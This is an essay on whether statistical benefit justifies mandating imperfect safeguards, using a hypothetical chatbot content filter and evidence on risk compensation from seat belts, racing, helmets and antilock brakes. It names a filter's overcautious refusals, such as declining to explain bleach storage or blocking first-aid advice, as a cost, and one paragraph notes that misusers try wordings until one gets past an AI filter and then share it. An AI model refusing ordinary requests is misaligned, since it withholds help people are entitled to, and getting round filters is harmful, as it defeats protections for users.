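# When Statistical Benefit Should Justify Mandating Imperfect AI Safeguards

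## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A safeguard is a part of a product, or a procedure around it, that makes harm less likely or less severe. Governments have long required some safeguards, such as seat belts in cars. AI systems now have them too, including content filters and monitoring layers. A content filter is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or redirects some of it. A monitoring layer is a person or program that watches an AI system at work and can flag or stop it. Neither works every time. In road safety, governments have already had to decide whether to require an imperfect safeguard because it lowers harm on average, and they now face the same question with AI. The usual legal tool is a mandate, which requires a product to carry a safeguard or meet a safety test.

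In an invented example, 1,000 people a year in some country injure themselves by following chatbots' advice on home repairs and cleaning chemicals. Engineers estimate that a content filter would prevent 300 of these injuries, or 30 percent, if nobody changed their behaviour. The share of harm a safeguard would remove under that condition is its engineering effect. The engineers also know that the filter cannot read photographs, so a user who sends a picture of two bottles and asks whether to mix them gets an unchecked answer. This is a known failure case, a situation in which people know in advance that the safeguard does not work or does harm. Some users also stop reading the label on the bottle when they see a notice that the answers have passed a safety check.

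The legislature needs to know the net effect, which is the change in total harm after behaviour has changed, including any harm the safeguard itself does. It also needs a baseline of what would have happened without the mandate. If companies serving 60 percent of users would install the filter on their own, at most 120 of the 300 prevented injuries are due to the law. That voluntary share is rarely zero. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the AI supply chain in which developers invest in safety without any law, because business customers pay more for an AI model that causes them fewer costly incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work over time is limited. It adds that companies have less reason to invest where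 harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### Four kinds of imperfection

The filter misses cases. The people it misses are no worse off than before, so long as they behave as before.

An imperfect safeguard also produces false positives, meaning that it blocks, sounds an alarm or brakes when there is no danger. For example, a chatbot's filter might refuse to explain how to store bleach. One refusal does little harm, but a popular chatbot might produce millions of them, and users who tire of refusals look for a product without the filter.

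A safeguard can also cause harm itself. If the filter blocks first-aid advice for a chemical burn, someone suffers an injury they would have avoided without the filter. People mind such injuries more than others, and many show betrayal aversion, which means they prefer less protection overall to protection that may itself cause the harm. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the best-known demonstration. Participants chose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. In a serious accident, the first car carried a 2 percent risk of death. The second carried a 1 percent risk, plus a 0.01 percent risk that the air bag itself would kill. In 10,000 such accidents, 200 people would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Most participants picked the first car, Newsday reported, although most chose the second when the experimenters attributed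 the extra risk to something other than the air bag.

Koehler and Gershoff, who ran the experiment, defended this preference against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable* (2005). They accept that people often judge by moral rules of thumb, but argue that aversion to betrayal is reasonable. In *Safety First?* (2011), they found that the aversion weakened when participants decided for another person instead of for themselves. Legislators nearly always decide for other people, so they may weigh these deaths more lightly than the public does.

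Finally, a safeguard can change behaviour. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels, or is, better protected. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described it as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. Overreliance means paying less attention, or checking less, because one trusts a safeguard beyond what it can do. (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the word more broadly, to include emotional dependence on AI.) The user who now tries a riskier repair is compensating, and the one who no longer reads the label is overrelying. Neither shows up when engineers test a filter on a fixed set of questions. This is one reason *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past technological disasters, holds that safety makes sense only in the context of use.

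### The offset formula

Write E for the engineering effect and b for the fraction by which risky behaviour rises. The safeguard leaves a share 1 − E of the old harm, and the change in behaviour multiplies what is left by 1 + b. So:

remaining harm = (1 − E)(1 + b)

as a share of the harm before. The break-even offset is the increase in risky behaviour that would cancel the safeguard's engineering effect. To find it, set remaining harm equal to 1 and solve for b:

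break-even offset = E / (1 − E)

For the filter, E is 0.30 and the break-even offset is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43 percent. If users become 10 percent less careful, injuries fall from 1,000 to 770 (0.70 × 1.10 = 0.77), so the filter still prevents 230. At 43 percent the benefit disappears, and at 50 percent the country has 1,050 injuries, 50 more than without the filter. The 43 percent is an average, so it could mean that all users become somewhat more careless, or that 43 in every 100 double their risk while the rest change nothing.

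Harm caused by the safeguard itself lowers the break-even offset. If blocked first-aid advice causes 20 injuries a year, 2 percent of the original total, the offset falls to (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.70, or 40 percent.

| Engineering effect | Rise in risky behaviour that halves the gain | Break-even offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 21% | 43% |
| 60% | 75% | 150% |
| 80% | 200% | 400% |
| 95% | 950% | 1,900% |

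A smaller rise in risk-taking is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard than of a strong one. Epidemiologists have used the same arithmetic for years. Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*, used a trial in which circumcision cut men's risk of infection by 60 percent. Circumcised men in that trial had 18 percent more sexual contacts than the comparison group. The researchers assumed a rise of 25 percent for a full programme, which leaves net protection of 50 percent, and calculated that risky behaviour would have to rise by 150 percent to cancel the benefit. With the lowest plausible protection, 34 percent, a rise of 52 percent would be enough. Ong, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, calculated that users of a preventive drug with 64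 percent effectiveness keep 43.2 percent of their original risk if their risk-taking rises by 20 percent. For vaccines, *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* estimates that risk-taking would have to increase 10 to 15 times to halve the benefit of a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy, but less than 1.3 times for one with 20 percent efficacy, where infection is uncommon.

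The evidence on the size of b is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had entirely offset the American car safety standards of the 1960s, but *Give PrEP a chance*, a later paper on HIV prevention, calls that result erroneous. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) sorted 24 changes to cars, roads and driving conditions by the gap between their expected and actual effects on safety. He modeled the actual effect as the engineering effect multiplied by 1 + f, where f is zero if nobody reacts and −1 if reactions cancel the whole effect. (In the notation above, f is −b divided by the break-even offset.) The cases ranged from larger safety gains than expected to reductions in safety. In one five-year study, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones, after adjusting for the number of people crossing, apparently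 because the paint made pedestrians more confident than drivers' behavior justified.

Evans did find that drivers respond to changes they can feel at the wheel. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, a car with stronger acceleration gave drivers half a second more margin for crossing in front of oncoming traffic, and they gave up 0.37 seconds of that by accepting shorter gaps. He knew of no measurable response to changes that road users could not perceive, such as a reinforcing beam inside a door. If this carries over to software, a filter that works silently should produce less carelessness than one marked by a badge. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports a field experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic that also points to partial compensation. People stood nearer to others when masks were involved, but the mask kept some of its benefit even on assumptions chosen to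 favour risk compensation.

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to risky behaviour, which Kahn and colleagues point out is true only while harm is rare. Where most people already come to harm, doubling the exposure cannot double the injuries. The formula also includes only the behaviour of the people protected. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* modelled a programme that would avert 11,200 infections over twenty years. If condom use then fell by 10 percent among all men with any foreskin cut, including those the programme had never treated, the country would end up with 4,120 more infections than without the programme. The equivalent for the filter would be people whose chatbot has no filter coming to believe that chatbots in general are now safe.

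Companies can also offset a safeguard. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for one use. Suppose that without regulation each adds one unit of safety, for a total of two. A regulator then requires the second company, but not the developer, to ensure that the product's total safety reaches 1.6. In their model, the developer can profit by investing nothing in safety, because the law obliges the second company to make up the shortfall, and the finished product's safety drops from 2 to 1.6. A well-chosen standard for both companies avoids this and can leave both better off.

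### Why a mandate needs more justification

A government can permit the filter, recommend it or mandate it. If it permits the filter, companies may install it and customers may avoid it. If it recommends the filter, it adds official advice or a published rating, but companies and customers can still choose. If it mandates the filter, companies can no longer offer the product without it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a British report on the ethics of state action on health, arranges such options on an "intervention ladder", from doing nothing at the bottom to removing choice at the top. Higher rungs require stronger justification. This applies to mandating a product safeguard for at least three reasons. The mandate binds people who would have declined the safeguard, including careful users who get its false alarms and almost none of its protection. It fixes a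 design, or at least a test, so an engineer with a better idea may have to wait for the rules to change. It also makes the state, along with the company, partly answerable for failures, such as an injury made worse because the compulsory filter blocked first-aid advice. People do seem to hold this against governments. In *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), an experiment with 888 Americans, acceptance of a vaccine fell most when the description attributed the risk of betrayal to scientists or government.

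Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and ladders*, argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions, and *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects to its assumption that people are freest when the state stays out. Someone who cannot judge which chatbot is safe may gain usable freedom from a law that makes all chatbots safer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics itself insists that doing nothing is also a decision with consequences for health. In its report, the Council asks whether a measure is likely to achieve its aim and whether a less intrusive one would do so adequately. A mandate for the filter looks weak on the second test if a recommendation would persuade nearly every company to install it.

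### Four positions on when to mandate

Some hold that the state should mandate a safeguard whenever it expects total harm to fall. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took a related view in 2017. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the commission as finding that automated driving is an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. The case for this position is strong because the 230 people whom the filter would spare are as real as anyone it harms, even though nobody will ever know who they are. Its weaknesses are that applying it requires a value for b before anyone has observed b, and that it does not address who bears the remaining harm.

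Others would mandate a safeguard only if it leaves no identifiable group worse off. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 injuries come from questions with photographs. The filter prevents none of these, but if the users who send photographs also become 10 percent less careful, their injuries rise to 110 while the national total falls to 770. Similarly, according to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, women who believe that a circumcised partner must be free of HIV may face a higher risk if condom use collapses, even as infections fall in the population. A government that knowingly accepts harm to a group owes it an explanation, and probably a remedy such as a specific warning. But as a strict veto, the rule would block almost every visible safeguard with a known failure case, because any added carelessness makes the uncovered group worse off.

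More cautious people want field evidence before a safeguard is mandated. Evans provides their best argument, which is that behavioural responses can be measured only after people start using the safeguard. But waiting two years for data on the filter would mean 460 more injuries if the estimate of 230 a year is right. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics allows for a middle course, in which the state may act where robust evidence does not exist if it gathers evidence as it goes.

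The remaining position is to rely on information and liability instead of mandates. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a health risk does not by itself mean that regulation is needed, and that agencies should look for cases where people misjudge a risk or the market does not account for it. On this view, companies would publish what the filter misses and pay damages when their advice injures someone, and customers would choose for themselves. This works best for adults who bear their own risks and can trace an injury to its cause, but badly for children, for bystanders who never chose the product, and for the diffuse harms that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

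### Why cars, and where the comparison breaks down

Car safety is the best place to test these positions because crashes kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. Researchers comparing two similar fleets need roughly 800 deaths in each to distinguish a 10 percent fall in deaths from chance, and national crash records can provide that many. Manufacturers also tend to introduce a device on some models before others, or in a single model year, so researchers can compare nearly identical cars with and without it. By contrast, hospital records usually don't show whether an injury followed a chatbot's advice.

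The comparison with braking systems has one serious limit, because people who misuse AI look for a safeguard's weak points. A braking system works about as well on icy roads this year as it did last year, so its engineering effect stays roughly as measured. Somebody who wants forbidden instructions from an AI model will try one wording after another, and can then share the one that works. Published failure cases also show such users how to get past the safeguard. If a filter stops 30 percent of the harm when tested and copied tricks cut that to 15 percent, the break-even offset drops from 43 percent to 18 percent even if nobody becomes more careless. The problem is much smaller for the home-repair filter, whose users don't want to get around it.

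## Seat belts and the dispute over how much drivers offset protection

Researchers have argued about the size of b, the rise in risky behaviour, since the US federal government set car safety standards in the mid-to-late 1960s. The standards required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. In the offset formula, that is an engineering effect of about 17 percent and a break-even offset of 20 percent, so a fairly modest rise in risky driving could have cancelled the whole benefit.

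### Peltzman's 1975 paper

Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that drivers had offset roughly all of the protection from safety standards. A literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes his method. Using American accident data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman related the death rate before regulation to income, the cost of an accident, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and a time trend. He then used that relationship to project the death rate after the mid-1960s without the standards, and found no gap between the projected and actual deaths. The result he put forward "most confidently" was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

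In the figures over time, the standards appeared to have saved some car occupants while more pedestrians died and more non-fatal accidents occurred. Peltzman read this as drivers responding sensibly to better protection, but he acknowledged that his comparison between states did not show the same pattern. He also counted as offsets both riskier driving and the safety equipment that people would have bought without any law, although that equipment belongs in the baseline. Even if his total was right, risk compensation accounted for only part of it.

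His theory was that a driver trades safety against "driving intensity", meaning anything that makes driving faster or more fun but also more dangerous. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, turns this into a model. Let x be the risk of an accident, y the driving intensity and S the quality of the car's safety features. The driver can choose any combination in which y = Sx, and wants to make (1 − x)y as large as possible. Substituting for y gives Sx(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5 whatever the value of S. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make the graph readable.) If S doubles, the risk would fall from 50 to 25 percent for a driver who kept the same intensity, but the driver in the model doubles the intensity, so the risk stays at 50 percent.

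That complete offset depends on the formula chosen for the driver's preferences. Suppose instead that the driver maximises −4x − 1/y, so each extra bit of speed is worth less than the one before. The risk again starts at 50 percent, but when S doubles it falls to about 35 percent, and the driver keeps more than half of the possible safety gain. LibreTexts therefore concludes that only data can settle the size of the effect.

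Critics challenged Peltzman's projection. According to *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, he chose some variables arbitrarily, some of them moved together, and he left out important factors. When reconstructed over time, his equations were too unstable to be useful for prediction, and his conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their accident record. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined too many kinds of deaths. A growing number of motorcyclists, for example, would increase deaths outside cars even if nobody drove a car differently. When Robertson modified the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed measures he considered distorting, it showed that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

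Two later re-estimates also disagreed with Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offset.

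Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in Chicago Booth Review, he calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still believes any regulation will cause some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only how much.

### Wilde's stronger claim

The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought drivers would offset all of the protection. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, somewhat like a thermostat's set temperature, and they adjust their behaviour whenever the risk they perceive differs from it. Hoyes and colleagues explain in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the target depends on the benefits and drawbacks of both cautious and dangerous behaviour. A seat belt changes none of these directly, so on Wilde's account drivers who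 feel safer will drive more dangerously until they return to the old level of risk.

Homeostasis is a much stronger claim than partial compensation. With partial compensation, b lies between zero and the break-even offset, and a good enough safeguard still saves lives. Under homeostasis, b always ends up at the break-even offset, however good the safeguard is, so almost every product mandate would be useless in the long run. Wilde recommended changing people's target level of risk by rewarding safe driving and crash-free records and punishing dangerous driving and crashes.

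His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Traffic deaths and injuries per person fell sharply at once, but accident rates returned to their previous levels within a year. This fits homeostasis, but drivers could also have simply taken more care because they expected confusion, then relaxed once they had learned the new rule. By then the roads were about as dangerous as before, so the return to the old accident rate is no evidence that drivers were restoring a target level of risk.

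Different findings would refute the two theories. Partial compensation predicts that people will take more risk with a noticeable safeguard than comparable people take without it. If careful comparisons kept finding no difference, the theory would be wrong for that safeguard, and if this happened for most safeguards, it would be wrong in general. Homeostasis also predicts that harm across the population will return to its earlier level unless the target has changed, so a lasting fall in deaths with no change in the target would refute it.

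Researchers have no agreed way to measure the target level of risk. According to Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik pointed out that the theory can therefore explain any finding. If accidents stay the same, a supporter can say the target did not change, and if they fall, that it did. American road deaths, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and LibreTexts notes that rates per person and per licensed driver lead to the same conclusion. A follower of Wilde can reply that Americans became less willing to take risks over those years, and nobody can check that reply without a measurement of the target from before the fall.

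### Tests on seat belt laws

Seat belts do not protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise after a belt law and nothing else has changed, drivers must be driving more dangerously. Most tests of whether drivers compensate for the added protection rely on this reasoning.

The early results pointed to a partial offset. Britain made belts compulsory from 31 January 1983, and Parliament asked the statisticians Harvey and Durbin to evaluate the law. According to Vrolix, they found 23 percent fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8 percent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 percent more among cyclists. They had less than two years of data from after the law took effect and did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. In states where the police could fine an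 unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, deaths rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. Evans and Graham accepted that there was some compensation but rejected homeostasis, because deaths among occupants fell about as much as engineers expected.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, improved on these studies by collecting data on belt use in each state. The data covered the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, during which every state except New Hampshire adopted a general belt law. Their main concern was reverse causation. People buckle up more where roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison may make belts appear to cause deaths.

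Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of belt use in three ways. In a simple comparison across states, 1 percent more belt use went with 0.11 percent more deaths among car occupants and 0.16 percent more among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This pattern had persuaded some earlier researchers that drivers offset much of the protection. They included Garbacz, who had changed his mind since 1985 after looking at belt use in New Zealand and the United States. When Cohen and Einav instead compared each state only with itself over time, more belt use went with fewer deaths in both groups. Finally, they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, reasoning that the date of a law depended mostly on politics and the legislative calendar. By this method, 1 percent more belt use cut occupant deaths by 0.13 percent. The estimate for people outside cars was a fall of 0.04 percent,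 which they could not distinguish from zero.

A result "not distinguishable from zero" is still compatible with a small effect. At the upper end of the usual 95 percent margin of error, raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would kill roughly 280 more people outside cars each year, compared with a total of about 5,000. Cohen and Einav estimate that the same increase would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives. When they left belt use out of the equation and looked directly at the laws, those that let police stop a car merely for an unfastened belt were associated with 8 or 9 percent more deaths outside cars. They could not explain this result, which disappeared when they used a different form of the equation.

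The federal government had expected the increase to save 5,536 lives, about twice Cohen and Einav's estimate or more. They attribute the gap to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use in roadside observations. Reckless drivers are probably the last to start wearing belts. A mandate can therefore save fewer lives than its engineering forecast even if drivers do not compensate by driving less carefully.

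*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimates, added data from 1998 to 2019, and used a newer statistical method designed for laws whose effects vary between places and over time. Laws that let police stop a car for an unfastened belt were still associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, according to the entry for FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* in an atlas of replications.

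Some drivers do seem to take more risks when they wear belts. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, describes a Dutch road test in which people who habitually refused to wear belts put them on at the experimenters' request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without belts. This is worrying because habitual refusers are the people a mandate would make wear belts. But if they kept driving that way after the American laws took effect, the extra danger was too small to show up clearly in deaths outside cars.

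### Tests on the race track

Two groups of economists studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, because they wanted a setting with less statistical noise than public roads. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that NASCAR's cars are similar, its drivers are all highly skilled, its rules require the safety equipment and it mostly avoids racing in the wet. Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that studying NASCAR let him follow the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

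Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, analysed races from 1972 to 1993. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, they found that accidents became more frequent as cars became safer, but a driver's chance of injury still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint nearly eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews.

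These racing results are the clearest evidence that drivers compensate, but they also count against risk homeostasis, since the drivers ended up much safer than before. They are a poor guide to how much drivers compensate on public roads, because a racing driver who takes a corner faster may win the race and so has more to gain than a commuter, who would save a minute.

### Helmets

The evidence on bicycle helmets is more mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) which found that helmets reduce injuries, with only limited evidence of any harmful effect. The individual studies it cites have conflicting findings on behaviour. One found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, another that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not, and a third that people who always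 wear one get into risky situations more often.

*Testing the risk compensation hypothesis for safety helmets* reports on 1,779 adult skiers and snowboarders in the 2003 season. Helmet wearers were less likely than others to say that they went faster or took on harder challenges. This is weak evidence against compensation, because cautious people may be more inclined to buy helmets and the participants reported their own behavior.

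Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, avoided that problem by assigning participants their headgear. They told participants they were fitting an eye tracker, and mounted it on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the task. The experiment shows that protective equipment can influence risk-taking without any conscious calculation, but cyclists in traffic, who can get hurt, may not behave the same way.

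### Hedlund's four conditions

To predict where compensation will occur, Hedlund proposed that users are unlikely to compensate if they do not notice the safeguard, if it does not affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if their behaviour is too tightly controlled to change. The table applies these four conditions to the studies above and to Evans's finding on hidden changes to cars. The entries under the conditions are judgements rather than measurements.

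| Safeguard | Noticed | Affects the user | Motive to take more risk | Free to do so | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing beam inside a car door | No | No | Weak | Yes | No measurable response (Evans) |
| Seat belt under American laws | Yes | Somewhat | Weak for most drivers | Yes | No significant rise in deaths outside cars (Cohen and Einav) |
| Head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes, within race rules | More accidents, few serious driver injuries (Pope and Tollison) |
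| Helmet as eye-tracker mount | Barely | Not physically protective | Weak | Yes | More risk-taking in the laboratory (Gamble and Walker) |

The first three rows fit Hedlund's conditions. A belt and a racing restraint are both obvious to the wearer and differ mainly in how much the wearer gains by offsetting the protection with riskier driving. Motive therefore seems to matter more than visibility once people have noticed the safeguard. The fourth row does not fit well, which suggests that the conditions describe deliberate compensation better than unconscious reactions. The conditions also share a weakness with Wilde's theory, because a researcher who already knows the result can score "motive" to match it. They can help in deciding on a mandate only if someone scores the safeguard before the data come in.

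Elvik also expects drivers to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that reduce injuries in a crash. Drivers can feel better brakes every day and quickly learn how much more risk they can take, whereas most never find out how well their belt works. The study of Munich taxis with antilock brakes is the best-known test of this idea. NASCAR's restraint is a partial exception because accidents rose even though it prevents injuries rather than crashes, but NASCAR drivers crash often enough to learn what it does.

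### Child-resistant caps and overreliance

People can also undo a safeguard for reasons other than seeking thrills or saving time on the road. In the early 1970s, the United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found no clear drop in aspirin poisonings among young children beyond the existing trend, and a rise in poisonings from painkillers that the rule did not cover. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into leaving medicines within reach. Some parents also left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance.

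The first explanation is overreliance, as with the chatbot user who stops reading labels. In the second, a parent leaves the cap off because it is a nuisance, not because they trust it too much. The cap no longer works in that household, so its engineering effect is lower than a laboratory test would suggest. A warning may help against overreliance, but the remedy for the nuisance is a cap that adults can open easily.

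The main reply came from Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency responsible for the rule. In a 1996 paper in *JAMA*, he estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut deaths of children under five from oral prescription drugs by about 45 percent, after allowing for the long-term decline in such deaths. He and Viscusi studied different medicines, so both could be partly right, but Rodgers's result makes it hard to believe that lulling cancels the benefit of such caps in general. The rise Viscusi found in poisonings from painkillers the rule did not cover is still a useful warning, because an evaluation of only the products a mandate covers would miss such harm.

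### The size of the offset and who bears it

No estimate of a complete offset for seat belts has held up well. Later re-analysis did not support Peltzman's. Calkins and Zlatoper compared 48 states in 1988 and 1997 and found that stricter belt laws were associated with more total deaths, at least in 1988. But that result may reflect other differences between states, which biased the simple comparisons that Cohen and Einav corrected. The plausible offset for belts ranges from roughly zero to the partial offset that Evans and Graham found.

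In the years that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads annually. At those levels, an 8 percent fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year. If deaths among people outside cars rose by 14.3 percent, the highest of Evans and Graham's three figures, 715 more of them would die each year, canceling about a quarter of the gain.

Nearly all of that loss would fall on people the belt does not protect. The engineering effect is zero for a bystander, so remaining harm is 1 + b, and any rise in risky driving increases it. In NASCAR, the extreme case, drivers were far safer after the restraint rule, but pit crews faced more danger.

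Bystanders also lower the break-even offset for the population as a whole. Suppose a safeguard cuts occupant deaths by 10 percent, and riskier driving raises everyone's risk of death by the same proportion. If all the victims were occupants, risky driving would have to rise by 11 percent to cancel the benefit. With 35,000 occupants and 5,000 others among the victims, a 9.6 percent rise would be enough. If bystanders made up half of all victims, the figure would be 5.3 percent. A regulator who measures harm only among a product's users will therefore overestimate how much offsetting the mandate can withstand.

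The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, argues that counting only deaths and injuries leaves out a benefit of more intense driving, which is that it saves time. He has a point about the driver's own risk, since someone who gives up part of a belt's protection to arrive sooner may be better off on balance. But pedestrians and cyclists save no time when a driver speeds, and they did not choose the trade, so a government should count the harm to them separately before it decides on a mandate.

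## Antilock brakes, which passed track tests but did not cut deaths

Antilock brakes (ABS) help drivers avoid crashes, whereas seat belts protect them during a crash, so Elvik's reasoning implies that drivers would compensate more for ABS than for belts. ABS performed almost flawlessly in track tests. But after ABS had been in use on American roads for a few years, researchers found no fall in deaths, and they still disagree about whether bolder driving was the reason.

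### The mechanism and its weak spot

Few drivers press the brake pedal with the right force in an emergency. Too little force lengthens the stop, and too much locks the wheels, making them slide. If the front wheels lock, the car goes straight on wherever the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Four-wheel ABS prevents both (Kahane and Dang, 2009, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*). When sensors detect that a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only needs to keep pressing the pedal firmly and steer.

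On most surfaces a rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, so ABS usually shortens the stop as well. Gravel is the known exception. Locked wheels push up a bank of loose stones in front of them, which slows the car, and ABS prevents this by keeping the wheels rolling. Soft snow has a similar effect.

Between 1988 and 1991 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, tested twelve cars and two light trucks at its track in Ohio. Drivers slammed on the brakes with the antilock system on and then off, and engineers recorded how far the vehicle travelled and whether it yawed, or swung out of line.

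| Surface | Stops with yawing, ABS off | Stops with yawing, ABS on | Stopping distance with ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 6 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 106 of 276 | 0 of 276 | 14% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 72 of 88 | 0 of 88 | 43% shorter |
| Wet epoxy, about as slippery as ice | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 10% shorter |
| Gravel | 24 of 41 | 0 of 42 | 28% longer |

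None of the 494 straight-line stops with ABS produced any yawing. Cars without ABS often spun 180 degrees or more when the surface was slippery under only one side of the vehicle. With ABS, drivers could also brake as hard as possible in a wet curve or while changing lanes and still steer where they meant to go.

The track tests differed from road driving in ways that later mattered. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, pointed out that the test drivers were experts who knew what was coming and approached each test at the same speed with or without ABS. On the road, a driver who trusts the system might go faster or follow more closely. Locked wheels also caused all the skids on the track, but many skids on the road start when a driver takes a corner too fast, and ABS does little about those.

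### Measuring the effect in traffic

Manufacturers began fitting ABS voluntarily, first on luxury models in 1985 and then on most General Motors cars in 1991 and 1992. This gave researchers a good comparison, because the 1992 Chevrolet Cavalier had ABS but was otherwise much like the 1991 model, which lacked it.

Kahane divided the number of crashes that ABS could affect (the response group) by the number that it could hardly affect (the control group), and compared this ratio for cars with and without ABS. He used a ratio because crash counts alone could mislead if there were more cars of one kind on the road, or if their owners drove further. The best control group would be cars that were standing still when another vehicle hit them, since their brakes made no difference. He used such cars for non-fatal crashes, but too few fatal crashes involved them. For fatal crashes he used collisions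 between vehicles on dry roads, after checking that ABS seemed to make little difference there.

National records of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 gave these counts for cars that ran off the road and then rolled over or hit a fixed object:

- without ABS, 431 run-off-road crashes and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.422
- with ABS, 463 run-off-road crashes and 858 control crashes, a ratio of 0.540

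The ratio of run-off-road crashes to control crashes was 28 percent higher for cars with ABS (0.540 versus 0.422). If ABS had made no difference, those cars would have had about 362 run-off-road crashes for their 858 control crashes, roughly 100 fewer than they had.

The result depends on the control group. If ABS had prevented 5 percent of the dry-road collisions, there would have been about 903 of them without it, and the rise would still be 21 percent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a 28 percent rise in crashes from 1993 to 1995. A Swedish team had reported in 1994 that cars with ABS had relatively fewer collisions with other vehicles and relatively more departures from the road.

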